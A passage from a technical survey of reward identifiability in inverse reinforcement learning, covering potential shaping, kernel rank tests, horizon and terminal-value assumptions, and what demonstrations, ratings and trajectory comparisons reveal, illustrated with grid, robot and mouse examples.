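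The condition also sharpens Theorem 3 of Cao and colleagues, which requires full access at some horizon of at least H when there is one starting state. By the argument above, H + 1 is such a horizon. With several starting states, the agent may reach different states from different starts.

Full access at H itself is not necessary. Suppose that from A an agent can go to B or C, and that C leads to B, B to D, and D back to A, whichever action it takes. With seven decisions from A, it can pass through the states in four ways:

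- A, B, D, A, B, D, A
- A, B, D, A, C, B, D
- A, C, B, D, A, B, D
- A, C, B, D, A, C, B

None of them ends in C, so there is no full access at horizon 7. But for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the four discounted sums of d are equal only if d is the same in all four states. The model is therefore strongly identifiable, although Theorem 4 doesn't establish this.

### Covering and full access

Covering concerns walks from an initial state-action pair to every pair, while full access concerns walks from a starting state to every state and leaves the first action open. Because the two conditions differ, Theorem 3 only appears to conflict with Kim and colleagues' remark that covering stops being necessary when the domain graph is not strongly connected.

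With a single starting state, this difference affects only the number of steps. If full access holds at some horizon of at least two decisions, the agent can return to its starting state. It can therefore take an action that can lead back to the start, and then reach every state from there in the same number of steps, so some initial pair covers the graph. In the three-state example of the previous section, full access takes three transitions and covering takes five.

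Theorem 3 therefore implies that covering remains necessary for a maximum-entropy agent with one starting state, even if the graph is not strongly connected. The remark is correct for models with several starting states, such as the earlier example with F and G.

Kim and colleagues' result applies to any proper model, but they have to assume weak identifiability to show that covering is sufficient. Cao and colleagues consider only the maximum-entropy agent and don't assume weak identifiability, which is why Theorem 4 can apply when transitions are random.

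### The kernel test

Shehab and colleagues give a test that is both necessary and sufficient. It works for random or deterministic transitions, any number of starting states and any finite horizon, provided R contains every reward. It starts from the soft Bellman equations, written so that everything unknown is on the left:

r(s,a) − V_t(s) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_(t+1)(s') = λ log π_t(a|s).

There is one linear equation for each time t, state s reachable at t, and action a. The unknowns are the rewards r(s,a) and the values V_t(s).

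When the right-hand sides are zero, these equations become the potential-shaping equations for d and Φ. Their solutions form the kernel of the system's matrix, and dropping Φ from each solution gives K, the set of undetectable differences used in the test for weak identifiability. K always contains the constant functions, so its dimension is at least 1. The model is strongly identifiable if and only if the dimension is exactly 1.

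The steps are:

1. Find the states that the agent can reach at each time.
2. Write down the equations for those states and times, with zero on the right.
3. Compute a basis of the solutions.
4. Keep only the reward part of each basis element, and compute the dimension of the space that these parts span.

The fourth step matters because the equations do not include the value of a state at a time when the agent cannot be there. That value can be any number, which enlarges the kernel without affecting the reward.

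For the two rooms with two decisions and γ = 1, the equations are

d(A, x) = d(A, y) = Φ_0(A) − Φ_1(B)

d(B, x) = d(B, y) = Φ_1(B).

We can choose Φ_0(A) and Φ_1(B) freely, so d can take any value in A and, independently, any value in B. The dimension is 2, and the model is not strongly identifiable.

If the agent can stay or move instead, it can be in either room at its second decision. The equations for that decision are

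d(A, stay) = d(A, move) = Φ_1(A)

d(B, stay) = d(B, move) = Φ_1(B),

and those for the first are

d(A, stay) = Φ_0(A) − Φ_1(A)

d(A, move) = Φ_0(A) − Φ_1(B).

Since d(A, stay) = d(A, move), the last two equations give Φ_1(A) = Φ_1(B). All four differences are then equal, so the dimension is 1 and the model is strongly identifiable.

The test needs no demonstrations, because the policy appears only on the right-hand side, which is now zero, so an experimenter can run it before collecting any data. A dimension of 1 also implies weak identifiability, but a larger dimension is inconclusive. The two rooms model and the two-state random environment both have dimension 2, but only the two rooms model is weakly identifiable.

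We can test the model of the agent by putting the observed policy back on the right side of the same equations. Shehab and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for some fixed reward exactly when these equations have a solution. Most policies give equations with no solution. For example, on the 5 by 5 grid, a policy has 1,125 free probabilities, while a reward has only 99 free numbers once we ignore the constant.

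By contrast, a reward that may change over time can explain any policy that gives every action positive probability. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* takes an intermediate approach, letting the reward change but as few times as possible. Its algorithm works backwards from the last decision, finds the longest stretch of time that a single reward can explain, and then begins a new stretch with a new reward. The paper proves that this procedure minimizes the number of changes.

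### How the calculations compare

On the same grid, the three matrices have very different sizes:

| Matrix | One row for each | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path matrix | trajectory | more than 10^15 | 100 |
| Full action-rank | sequence of actions | about 10^9 | 25 |
| Kernel test | time, state and action | 1,500 | 475 |

The 475 columns correspond to 100 rewards and 15 × 25 = 375 values. There are 1,500 rows if the agent can be in every cell at every time. If it starts in a corner and can only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, it cannot reach some cells at first, so 1,100 rows are enough. A laptop can handle a system of this size in about a second.

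Shehab and colleagues note that their test takes polynomial time, whereas checking Cao and colleagues' condition takes time exponential in the horizon. The exponential time comes from listing all the action sequences, but the rank can be computed without listing them. Each sequence so far can be described by 50 numbers, which are the expected visits to each cell and the probability of being in each cell now. The next action changes these numbers by a linear map, so one need only carry forward at most 50 linearly independent lists and apply each action to them. Plans that react to the state require 76 maps per step instead of 4. The kernel test still has the advantage that it doesn't require full access.

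Either calculation gives a yes-or-no answer, which can hide how weak the evidence is. Suppose the robot's wheels slip so often that "go" takes it out of the dock only one time in a hundred. The model is still strongly identifiable with two decisions. But the first decision reflects only a hundredth of the difference in value between the field and the dock, so the observer has to multiply by 100 to recover it. With λ = 1, an error of 0.05 in the measured log odds becomes an error of 5 in the reward.

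For a related system of equations, Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is zero because of the undetectable constant.) A large ratio means that small errors in the policy can cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues say a similar observation applies to their finite-horizon results.

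### Experiments on a grid

Shehab and colleagues apply the test to three versions of this grid, in which the actions are up, down, left and right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent moves at random to one of the four neighbouring cells or stays where it is. It has a single starting cell, and the reward can be any function of state and action. (They also test rewards built from a few known features.)

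In the first version, the agent can move freely. The dimension of K is 1 for every starting cell, so the model is strongly identifiable. Corollary 2 cannot show this, because an interior cell has five possible next states and only four actions.

Without the transitions that leave the agent in the same cell, the model is no longer strongly identifiable. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every move then takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, as in the mouse's maze without a resting place. After 15 moves the agent must be on the opposite colour from where it started, so about half the cells are out of reach after the last decision.

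The first version is identifiable, so the chance of staying put must vary somewhere on the grid, presumably at the edges, where some moves would take the agent off the grid. If the chance were the same for every action in every cell, the agent could not influence how much time it spends on each colour, and a bonus for all black cells would be undetectable.

The other two versions restrict movement:

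| Grid | Starting cell | Strongly identifiable? | Cells with free rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | any | yes | none |
| A strip that the agent can leave but not enter | inside the strip | no | the strip |
| A wall that allows only upward moves in the left column | bottom left corner | no | the left column |

In the third grid, the agent has to climb the left column before it can reach the rest. If it never comes back to that column, it visits each cell there once, at a fixed time, so a bonus in any of these cells raises every return by the same amount. Shehab and colleagues say the rewards in these cells can be changed arbitrarily. However, the change must be the same for all actions in a cell, because they all lead upwards and the agent's choice among them shows how their rewards differ.

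If the agent could wait in the corridor or re-enter it from the side, its choices would show how the rewards there compare with those elsewhere. An experimenter who can't remove a one-way corridor could therefore let the agent wait inside it and then run the kernel test on the new design.

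## What if the horizon is infinite or the terminal value unknown?

The kernel test assumes that the observer knows how many decisions the agent has and what the final state is worth, and that the reward stays the same throughout. Under these assumptions, the last decision shows how the actions in a state compare, because nothing of unknown value follows it, and earlier decisions then show how the states compare. If any one of the assumptions fails, a single environment with at least two states cannot be strongly identifiable, however many demonstrations the observer has.

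### When there is no last decision

With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, the time left never changes, so a maximum-entropy agent has one policy for all times and one value V(s) for each state. The formula that gives the reward from behaviour loses its time index:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

Cao and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that V can be any function. For each V, the formula gives exactly one reward, and π is the optimal policy for that reward. The chosen V solves the reward's soft Bellman equations by construction, and these equations have only one solution when γ is below 1.

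Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A grid with 25 states and 4 actions has 100 rewards. The policy gives three independent probabilities in each state, 75 in total, leaving 25 numbers free. One of these is the usual added constant. Every decision gives the same 75 probabilities, whereas with a finite horizon each decision gives a new set.

The example of the robot at its dock shows how misleading the free numbers can be. Suppose the robot runs forever with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

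| State | Action | r | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | stay | 0 | 0 |
| dock | go | −1 | 17 |
| field | stay | 2 | 0 |
| field | go | 0 | −20 |

Under either reward, the robot leaves the dock with probability 0.82 and stays in the field with probability 0.99. But under r the robot gains by being in the field, while under r̂ the field is worth nothing, the drive out earns 17 and the drive home costs 20. (r̂ is r shaped with Φ equal to 0 at the dock and −20 in the field.)

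The returns still agree. If the robot goes out at once and stays out, its return under r is −1 + 2(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 17, and its return under r̂ is also 17. With deterministic transitions, the shaping terms cancel along any trajectory and leave only Φ(s_0), because γ^t Φ(s_t) shrinks to zero. So every infinite-horizon model with deterministic transitions is weakly identifiable.

The finite-horizon test for weak identifiability requires each admissible Φ to have the same value in all states that can follow an action. With an infinite horizon every Φ is admissible, so the model is weakly identifiable only if each action the agent can take has a single possible outcome. The robot whose wheels slip one time in ten is therefore not even weakly identifiable with infinitely many decisions, although it is strongly identifiable with two.

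A long finite horizon is not much better in practice than an infinite one if the observer misses the end. With γ = 1, the robot leaves the dock with probability 0.27, 0.69, 0.84, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.87 when it has one to six decisions left, respectively. The probability hardly changes when more decisions remain. Nearly all the evidence that distinguishes r from its shaped alternatives therefore comes from the last few decisions.

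### When the final state has an unknown value

Now suppose there is a last decision, but the observer does not know what the state after it is worth to the agent. Call this terminal value g(s). Take any function Φ of the state that does not vary with time, and change both the reward and the terminal value:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Φ(s'),

ĝ(s) = g(s) + Φ(s).

By backward induction, every value V_t(s) rises by Φ(s) and no choice probability changes. If the terminal value is known, Φ must be zero after the last decision, which rules out most changes of this kind. Any Φ is possible when the terminal value is unknown, because the terminal value can also rise by Φ.

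The robot with two decisions and γ = 1 has the same transitions as the stay-or-move example, which is strongly identifiable when the terminal value is zero. Let Φ be 0 at the dock and 5 in the field. This changes the rewards from (0, −1, 2, 0) to (0, −6, 2, 5), and the field gains a terminal value of 5.

| Actions | Final state | Return under r | Return under r̂ | Return under r̂ plus terminal value |
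|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay, go | field | −1 | −6 | −1 |
| go, stay | field | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| go, go | dock | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The agent's behavior depends on the total in the last column, which matches the return under r, so the behavior stays the same. The observer can no longer compare the returns of trajectories that end in different states, and the model is not even weakly identifiable.

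If a model is strongly identifiable when the terminal value g is known, then the reward has exactly one free number per state when g is unknown, as many as with an infinite horizon. The unknown g adds one free number per state to the usual constant, but we must subtract one from the total because raising g equally in every state changes neither the behaviour nor the reward needed to explain it.

This situation arises whenever a recording stops before the agent does, because the state at the end of the recording is worth whatever the agent can still obtain from it. Economists call such data a short panel, and Arcidiacono and Miller studied identification from it in 2020. Suppose the robot makes three decisions, but the observer records only two and assumes that nothing follows. The observer will infer the rewards 0, 0.81, 2 and −1.81. The inferred reward for the drive out is 0.81, although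 its true reward is −1, because the inferred value includes the reward that the robot still expected to collect in the field.

Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues allows the terminal value to be any known function g, not just zero. An unknown g is also harmless if it is the same in every state. An experimenter can arrange this for a mouse in a maze by returning it to the same cage after every trial, wherever the trial ended. This fails if the mouse can carry cheese out, unless the state includes whether it is holding any.

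### When the reward changes over time

If the reward can differ from one decision to the next, any values V_0, …, V_(H−1) fit the observed policy, so each state has one free number at each time. If the agent can be in any cell at any time, the 5 by 5 grid with 15 decisions has 375 free numbers among 1,500 rewards.

We can also treat time as part of the state. A changing reward then becomes a fixed reward on pairs of an original state and a time, and the agent never visits the same pair twice. As in tree-shaped processes, no decision lets us compare spending more and less time in one of these new states.

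| What the observer lacks | Free numbers | On the 5 by 5 grid | Are returns determined if transitions are deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (strongly identifiable model) | 1 | 1 of 100 | yes |
| a last decision | one per state | 25 of 100 | yes |
| the terminal value | one per state | 25 of 100 | only between trajectories with the same first and last states |
| a reward that stays the same | one per state and time | 375 of 1,500 | yes |

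An observer who wrongly assumes a fixed reward may be unable to detect the mistake from the policy. Suppose the robot has a full battery at its first decision, so there is no penalty for going out, and the usual rewards apply at its second. It then leaves the dock at its first decision with probability 0.86 instead of 0.69. An observer who believes that the penalty is always 1 will explain this by raising both rewards in the field by 1. With two decisions, any policy that gives every action positive probability fits some fixed reward, because there are three reward differences to match three observed log odds. A third decision adds two more log odds, so if the reward changes over time, usually no fixed reward will fit.

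Whether a fixed reward is plausible depends on the agent and the length of the trial. A hungry mouse that finds the cheese early may care less about it afterwards. The observer can sometimes repair the model by adding hunger to the state, but then has to infer the rewards of more states from the behaviour.

### The same problem in economics

Economists reached the infinite-horizon result about two decades before the work on maximum-entropy agents. They used the models with hidden payoffs described earlier, which they call dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the utility of a choice is the reward r(s,a), and the conditional choice probabilities are the policy.

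Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two utility functions lead to the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping. They also showed that if the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state, then the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor determine all the other rewards exactly, including the constant.

Let a_s be the action whose reward is known in state s, and suppose this reward is zero. Substituting it into the formula for r gives

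V(s) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a_s) V(s') − λ log π(a_s|s).

Each state has one equation and one unknown value, and the solution is unique for γ below 1. Once the values are known, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

Kang cites Rust (1994) as one of the sources of this standard approach and gives Rust's model of bus maintenance as an example. The known action in that model is replacing the engine. The analyst takes its cost from outside the data, which is a sound use of the assumption because an engine has a price.

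Often, though, analysts simply set the reward of some convenient action to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since every policy is consistent with some reward that has a zero in that place. This also means that an analyst cannot tell from any policy whether the zero is wrong. An analyst who watches the infinite-horizon robot and sets the reward of staying to zero in both places will recover exactly (0, 17, 0, −20). The zero is correct at the dock but wrong by 2 in the field, and that error accumulates over all the time the robot spends there, so the inferred reward for going out is wrong by 18.

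### A second environment or discount factor

Instead of assuming part of the reward, an observer can watch agents with the same reward in two environments. Let P and P̃ be the transition probabilities, γ and γ̃ the discount factors, π and π̃ the policies, and V and Ṽ the values. Each environment gives an expression for the same r(s,a). Setting the two equal gives

V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') − Ṽ(s) + γ̃ Σ_s' P̃(s'|s,a) Ṽ(s') = λ log( π̃(a|s) / π(a|s) ).

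Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and each state has two unknown values. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if, with the right-hand sides set to zero, every solution has a constant V or a constant Ṽ. They prove in Theorem 2 that the two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, provided some single reward explains both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a rank calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each action a has a block of |S| rows containing the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ̃P̃_a side by side, where I is the identity matrix and P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a. Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a single matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For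 the grid, the matrix has 100 rows and 50 columns and must have rank 49. With three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

The condition is simpler if only the discount factor differs and the environment stays the same. The reward is then identifiable exactly when no non-constant function of the next state has the same expected value under all the actions in each state. The robot's environment meets this condition because staying and going lead to different states. If we observe the robot with γ = 0.9 and again with γ = 0, we can easily rule out the misleading reward from the earlier table, because at γ = 0 the robot would leave the dock with probability 0.27 under r and almost certainly under r̂.

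The condition fails for the mouse that must move to a neighbouring cell at every decision. From any cell, all its moves lead to cells of the same colour, so a function that is 1 on black cells and 0 on white ones has the same expected value under every action. Watching patient and impatient mice would not reveal how the rewards on the two colours compare, although it would if the mice could rest in one cell.

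An experimenter cannot set an animal's discount factor directly, but can end each trial with a fixed probability after each decision. For an agent that knows this probability, a 0.5 chance of continuing has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 0.5, as long as ending the trial has the same value wherever it happens.

Cao and colleagues checked that one policy is not enough to identify the reward, but two policies with different discount factors are. They generated a random Markov decision process with 10 states and 5 actions, then fitted a reward to the exact policy for γ = 0.95, starting the optimisation from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy very closely but did not match the true reward. When they added the exact policy for γ = 0.25, all six runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with some remaining error. Cao and colleagues attribute this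 error, which was about a tenth as large as before, to the optimisation.

Adding environments does not help identify rewards for things the agent never influences. Rolland and colleagues call a part of the state exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and give weather, customer demand and stock prices as examples. In any environment where the agent cannot change the weather, a bonus for every rainy day adds the same expected amount to every policy's return, so it never affects the agent's choices, even when the horizon is finite. Many realistic models are therefore not strongly identifiable, whatever the experimental design.

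This approach also assumes that the two agents have the same reward. The assumption is most convincing when they are the same individual before and after a change that affects only the transitions, such as a road closure, since two different people may want different things. The equations can be used to partly check this assumption. The grid has 100 equations but only 49 independent combinations of the unknown values, so two unrelated rewards would usually produce a contradiction. The robot has four equations and three independent combinations, so a mismatch can more easily go unnoticed.

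Errors in the transition probabilities can also make an unidentifiable model look identifiable. In the two-room example, the agent changes rooms with probability 0.9 whichever action it takes. An observer might estimate this probability from data as 0.902 for one action and 0.897 for the other. The rank condition would then hold only because of estimation error. Rolland and colleagues warn about this sensitivity and give a separate condition for approximate transition probabilities.

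### Rewards that depend only on the state

Sometimes an observer is willing to assume that the agent cares about where it is, and not about what it does there. Write the reward as r(s). The rewards of two actions in the same state are then equal, and any preference between them must come from what follows:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ_s' ( P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b) ) V(s').

The policy thus reveals differences in the expected value of the next state. Cao and colleagues show in Corollary 3 that with an infinite horizon, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these differences determine V up to a constant. (γ must be positive, since an agent that ignores the future would have no reason to prefer any action.) This means that no non-constant function of the next state has the same expected value under all the actions in each state. Rolland and colleagues note that this is the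 same condition as for two discount factors in one environment.

With deterministic transitions, we can check this by drawing links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either of them from some common state, and states joined by a chain of links also count as linked. The reward is identifiable if and only if all states are linked. The robot's dock and field are linked because it can move to either from the dock. The original two rooms, A and B, are not linked because each leads only to the other.

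The link condition is stricter than aperiodicity. In the earlier three-state example, the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. B and C are linked through A, but no state leads to both A and another state. With γ = 0.9, we can add 1 to the reward in A and subtract 0.9 from the reward in B. After the start, the agent can enter A only from B, so the loss in B cancels the discounted gain in A. The change does not affect the agent's choices, although the same graph is strongly identifiable for a finite horizon of at least five decisions when γ = 1.

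Fu, Luo and Levine stated a similar result in their 2018 work on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues point out that the condition in that result did not make clear what the actions had to be able to do. If transitions are random, all the states may be linked even when the agent has only one action, but its behaviour then carries no information about the reward because it never makes a choice. Cao and colleagues show that the links are sufficient for random transitions if every state has enough independent actions, in the sense of their Corollary 2.

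The adversarial method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent. The classifier's score is g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the value. Kang shows that if training succeeds perfectly, the score equals log π(a|s), which the observer could have calculated from the policy. g and h can be separated if g depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently linked. Kang emphasises that the ambiguity returns if any of these conditions fails.

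Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is reasonable when the task is to bring about some situation, such as a tidy room, but less so when effort matters. The observer can test this assumption, because the equations above have no solution for most policies. The assumption fails for the infinite-horizon robot, whose log odds of driving out and of driving home add up to −3. With a state-only reward, they would add up to zero.

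A false assumption can also pass the test. Suppose the road home runs downhill, so that driving out earns 1 less than staying and driving home earns 1 more. The log odds now add up to zero. If staying earns 0 at the dock and 2 in the field, an observer who assumes a state-only reward will find one that fits perfectly. That reward has no penalty for the climb, and it makes the field worth 1.89 more than the dock instead of 2.

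### Rewards built from known features

A less drastic assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with only the weights unknown. Rawat and Rust, for instance, describe how Google Maps trip data revealed travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

If r and r̂ are both weighted sums of the features, so is their difference d. For a given environment and horizon, let K again be the set of differences that leave behaviour unchanged. Shehab and colleagues show that the observer need only consider differences that are both in K and a weighted sum of the features. The model is strongly identifiable if all such differences are constant. If zero is the only such difference, the observer learns the reward exactly, not just up to a constant.

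The 5 by 5 grid with a wall illustrates this. An agent starting in the bottom left corner has to climb the left column, and some rewards in that column are free. A second version of the example places a burger joint and a vehicle charging station on the grid. If the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the negative distances to these two landmarks, counted in steps along rows and columns, two weights replace 100 separate rewards.

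All four landmark placements tested make the model strongly identifiable. Three of them allow the reward to be recovered exactly, and the fourth allows it to be recovered only up to a constant. This can happen only if the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the distances from each cell to the two landmarks then add up to 8. Raising both weights by the same amount therefore lowers every reward by the same amount, which no behaviour can reveal.

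The features link the rewards in the left column to those elsewhere, where the agent's choices are informative. But if this assumption is wrong in the left column, the agent's behaviour will not reveal the error. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 1 in one of these cells because the wall shades it. If this change belongs to K, the agent behaves exactly as it would without the shade. The observer will recover the landmark weights correctly, find a perfect fit and conclude that shade is worth nothing.

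For two agents with infinite horizons, Rolland and colleagues add one column to their matrix for each of k linearly independent features. If some weighted sum of the features is a non-zero constant, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| + k − 1. If no weighted sum is a non-zero constant, a rank of 2|S| + k guarantees that the reward can be recovered exactly.

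### Rewards that change in a simple way

When the reward varies with time, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* replaces the assumption of a fixed reward with a preference for simple changes. One option is to use the algorithm described earlier to look for the reward with the fewest switches.

The proof that this algorithm minimises the number of switches relies on whether one reward can explain a stretch of decisions being independent of the value of the state at its end. The printed argument for this step changes the reward at the last decision of the stretch, so the reward is no longer constant. We can repair the argument with the construction for unknown terminal values, which uses the same shaping that makes rewards hard to identify. If a constant reward explains the stretch with one terminal value, shaping it with the difference between the two terminal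 values gives a constant reward that explains the stretch with the other.

The smallest number of switches is well defined, but the reward that achieves it may not be unique. Suppose the robot makes three decisions with γ = 1, and no fixed reward explains its behaviour. One switch, just before the third decision, is always enough, since some fixed reward can explain the first two. But the third decision then has its own reward, and we cannot tell from a single decision how the dock and the field compare. We can add 5 to both rewards in the field at the third decision if, at the first two, we also subtract 5 from the reward for driving out and add 5 to the reward for driving home. The robot behaves as before and there is still only one switch, so we cannot choose between the two explanations by preferring fewer switches.

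In the paper's experiments, the agent moved around a 5 by 5 grid for 50 decisions, and its reward switched five times at random points. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches for each of ten random reward functions. Given a policy estimated from 200,000 demonstrations, it returned only 1.1 switches on average, because a simpler reward can explain imprecise data.

Assuming that the reward switches only a few times makes sense for an agent that moves from one task to another, such as one that explores until it is thirsty and then heads for water. The assumption is wrong if the agent's thirst grows gradually, so the paper also considers rewards that are weighted sums of a few fixed but unknown features, with weights that change over time. If we write the reward at each time as a column of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the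 rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

In a test of this on a reward with two features, one for being at home and one for being at the water, the recovered features closely matched the true ones. However, different sets of features can produce the same rewards, and the recovered set was aligned with the true one before the comparison, which an observer who did not already know the true features could not do.

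Even in the best case, a reward that changes over time has one undetectable constant for each decision. If an agent gets an extra 3 for everything it does in the afternoon, all its options improve equally, so its choices stay the same. Under a rule that favours few switches in the reward, the inferred reward will not change at noon.

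## What do ratings and comparisons of trajectories identify?

Instead of watching an agent act, an observer can ask a judge to rate trajectories or to say which of two is better. A judge can compare a lucky outcome directly with an unlucky one, whereas an agent can influence only their probabilities.

### Ratings

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that receives one score for each trajectory, the sum of the trajectory's rewards. They estimate the rewards of single state-action pairs by least squares, choosing the rewards whose sums come closest to the scores. With exact scores, the learner must solve M r = returns, where M is the path matrix. Random errors in the scores make no difference in the long run if they average to zero.

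In the uniformly random environment, ratings, unlike demonstrations, identify how rewards in the ordinary state O compare with those in the special state S. The trajectory (O, 1), (O, 1) has return 2r(O, 1), so half its score is r(O, 1). Subtracting r(O, 1) from the scores of three other trajectories gives the other three rewards. This leaves no unknown additive constant, because scores give the returns themselves as well as the differences between them.

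In the original two rooms, ratings still cannot reveal a bonus of 5 in A and a penalty of 5 in B, because the two cancel in every return. This ambiguity does not matter if the learner only has to score highly in the same environment. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies learners that have only a fixed set of data.

### Comparisons with errors

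The usual model of a judge who compares trajectories is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers τ to τ') = exp(β r(τ)) / ( exp(β r(τ)) + exp(β r(τ')) ).

The larger β is, the less often the judge errs. The log odds are β(r(τ) − r(τ')), so an observer who knows β and these probabilities can calculate the difference between any two returns. (As with λ, the observer has to know β to learn the scale of the rewards.)

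This calculation does not involve the transition probabilities, so it also works in random environments. In the fork-in-the-road example, the change that did not affect the agent's behaviour raised the return for one outcome of the left road by 1 and lowered it for the other by 9. With β = 1, this change would shift a judge's log odds between the two outcomes by 10.

If the judge compares only trajectories with the same starting state, two rewards fit the data equally well exactly when they are trajectory equivalent. If the judge also compares trajectories across starting states, the returns under two rewards that fit equally well can differ only by one constant shared by all starting states, which is the strong trajectory equivalence of Shehab and colleagues. One such comparison for each additional starting state is enough. With three decisions in the two rooms, for example, an agent behaves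 identically under r and r̂, but a judge with β = 1 would prefer the best trajectory from B to the best one from A with probability 0.73 under r and about 0.0001 under r̂.

The observer must still infer rewards from returns. With one starting state, comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant exactly when the path matrix has full rank. This test is always valid for comparisons, whereas for demonstrations it was valid only if the model was weakly identifiable. Random transitions can even help, because each possible random outcome adds a trajectory to compare and a row to the matrix. For example, when the door between the two rooms sticks one time in ten, the observer cannot learn from demonstrations how the rooms compare, but a judge can compare a trajectory with both decisions in A to one with a decision in each room.

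### Trajectories that never end

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the corresponding results for infinite horizons with γ below 1. Their rewards R(s,a,s') may also depend on the next state. They show that logistic comparisons of whole trajectories, across all starting states, determine the reward up to potential shaping with a Φ that has the same value in every starting state. (Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach also stay free.)

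The proof compares trajectories that begin the same way. Suppose the returns of two rewards differ by the same constant on all trajectories, and fix a path to any reachable state s. Under each reward, the path contributes the same amount to the return whatever follows, so the returns from s onward must also differ by a constant on all continuations. This constant depends only on s and serves as Φ(s).

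When rewards depend only on the state and action, the shaped reward must not depend on the next state. So Φ must have the same value in all states that can follow a given state and action, which is the earlier condition for weak identifiability. Every Φ meets this condition when transitions are deterministic, so a judge of whole trajectories cannot distinguish the true rewards (0, −1, 2, 0) of the robot that runs forever from (0, 17, 0, −20). In the uniformly random environment, any state can follow any action, so Φ must be constant and comparisons determine the reward up to a constant.

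Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that for state-action rewards, noisily rational behaviour and logistic comparisons of trajectories leave the same ambiguity. This is true for deterministic transitions and one starting state, but not in general. In the uniformly random environment, for example, a bonus in the special state doesn't change behaviour, but it does change the returns that a judge compares. They seem to have overlooked that shaping a reward and then averaging it over the next states gives a reward that depends only on the state and action, even if the shaped reward also depended on the next state.

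### Comparing parts of trajectories

Comparisons of single steps reveal the difference in reward between any two state-action pairs, so they identify the reward up to state-action equivalence. Skalse and colleagues prove that logistic comparisons of all possible fragments, including the empty one, determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. The empty fragment has return 0, so the log odds of preferring a single step to it are β times the reward of that step.

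It is doubtful whether people can make such a judgement, since they would have to decide whether one step is better than nothing. Skalse and colleagues attribute the result to the very flexible comparisons they allow, and leave open what happens if fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

Suppose γ = 1, the domain graph is strongly connected, and the judge compares fragments of exactly n steps that may start anywhere. Any n + 1 consecutive steps contain two such fragments, one without the last step and one without the first. They share all their other steps, so comparing them shows how the reward of the first step differs from that of the last. The observer can therefore compare the rewards of any two pairs that are n steps apart and, by repeating this, can compare all pairs if n and the period of the graph have no common factor above 1. If they share a factor g above 1, a bonus in every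 g-th class of the graph adds the same amount to every fragment, so the judge's choices don't reveal it. The two rooms have period 2, so fragments of one or three steps determine the rewards up to a constant, but fragments of two steps do not.

### Comparisons without errors

A judge who never errs gives less information than one who errs in a known way, because error-free comparisons show only the order of the returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* illustrates this with a choice between a safe action, which gives 0, and a risky one, which gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. An error-free judge ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss, whatever the size of the prize, so these rankings don't determine which action is better. The risky action has the higher expected return only if the prize is more than 10.

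With β = 1, a logistic judge would prefer 0 to the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. The frequency of these mistakes is the only evidence about the size of the prize. Skalse and colleagues stress that this evidence depends on the assumed form of the errors. If a judge instead errs in one comparison out of ten, however large the difference, the comparisons reveal only the order of the options.

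Comparisons by an error-free judge reveal more about returns if they include gambles. Suppose the judge compares a guaranteed return of 0 with a gamble that gives the prize with probability p and −10 otherwise. The judge is indifferent at p = 0.476 if the prize is 11, and at p = 0.526 if it is 9. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences between gambles determine returns up to a constant and a positive scale factor.

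Apart from rewards for transitions that are impossible or out of reach, Skalse and colleagues find that the following remain free:

| Judgements | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Returns of whole trajectories | shaping with Φ = 0 in every starting state |
| Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states |
| Logistic comparisons of fragments | nothing |
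| Error-free comparisons of fragments | at least the scale |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | at least the scale and the shaping in the second row |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over whole trajectories | the scale and the shaping in the second row |

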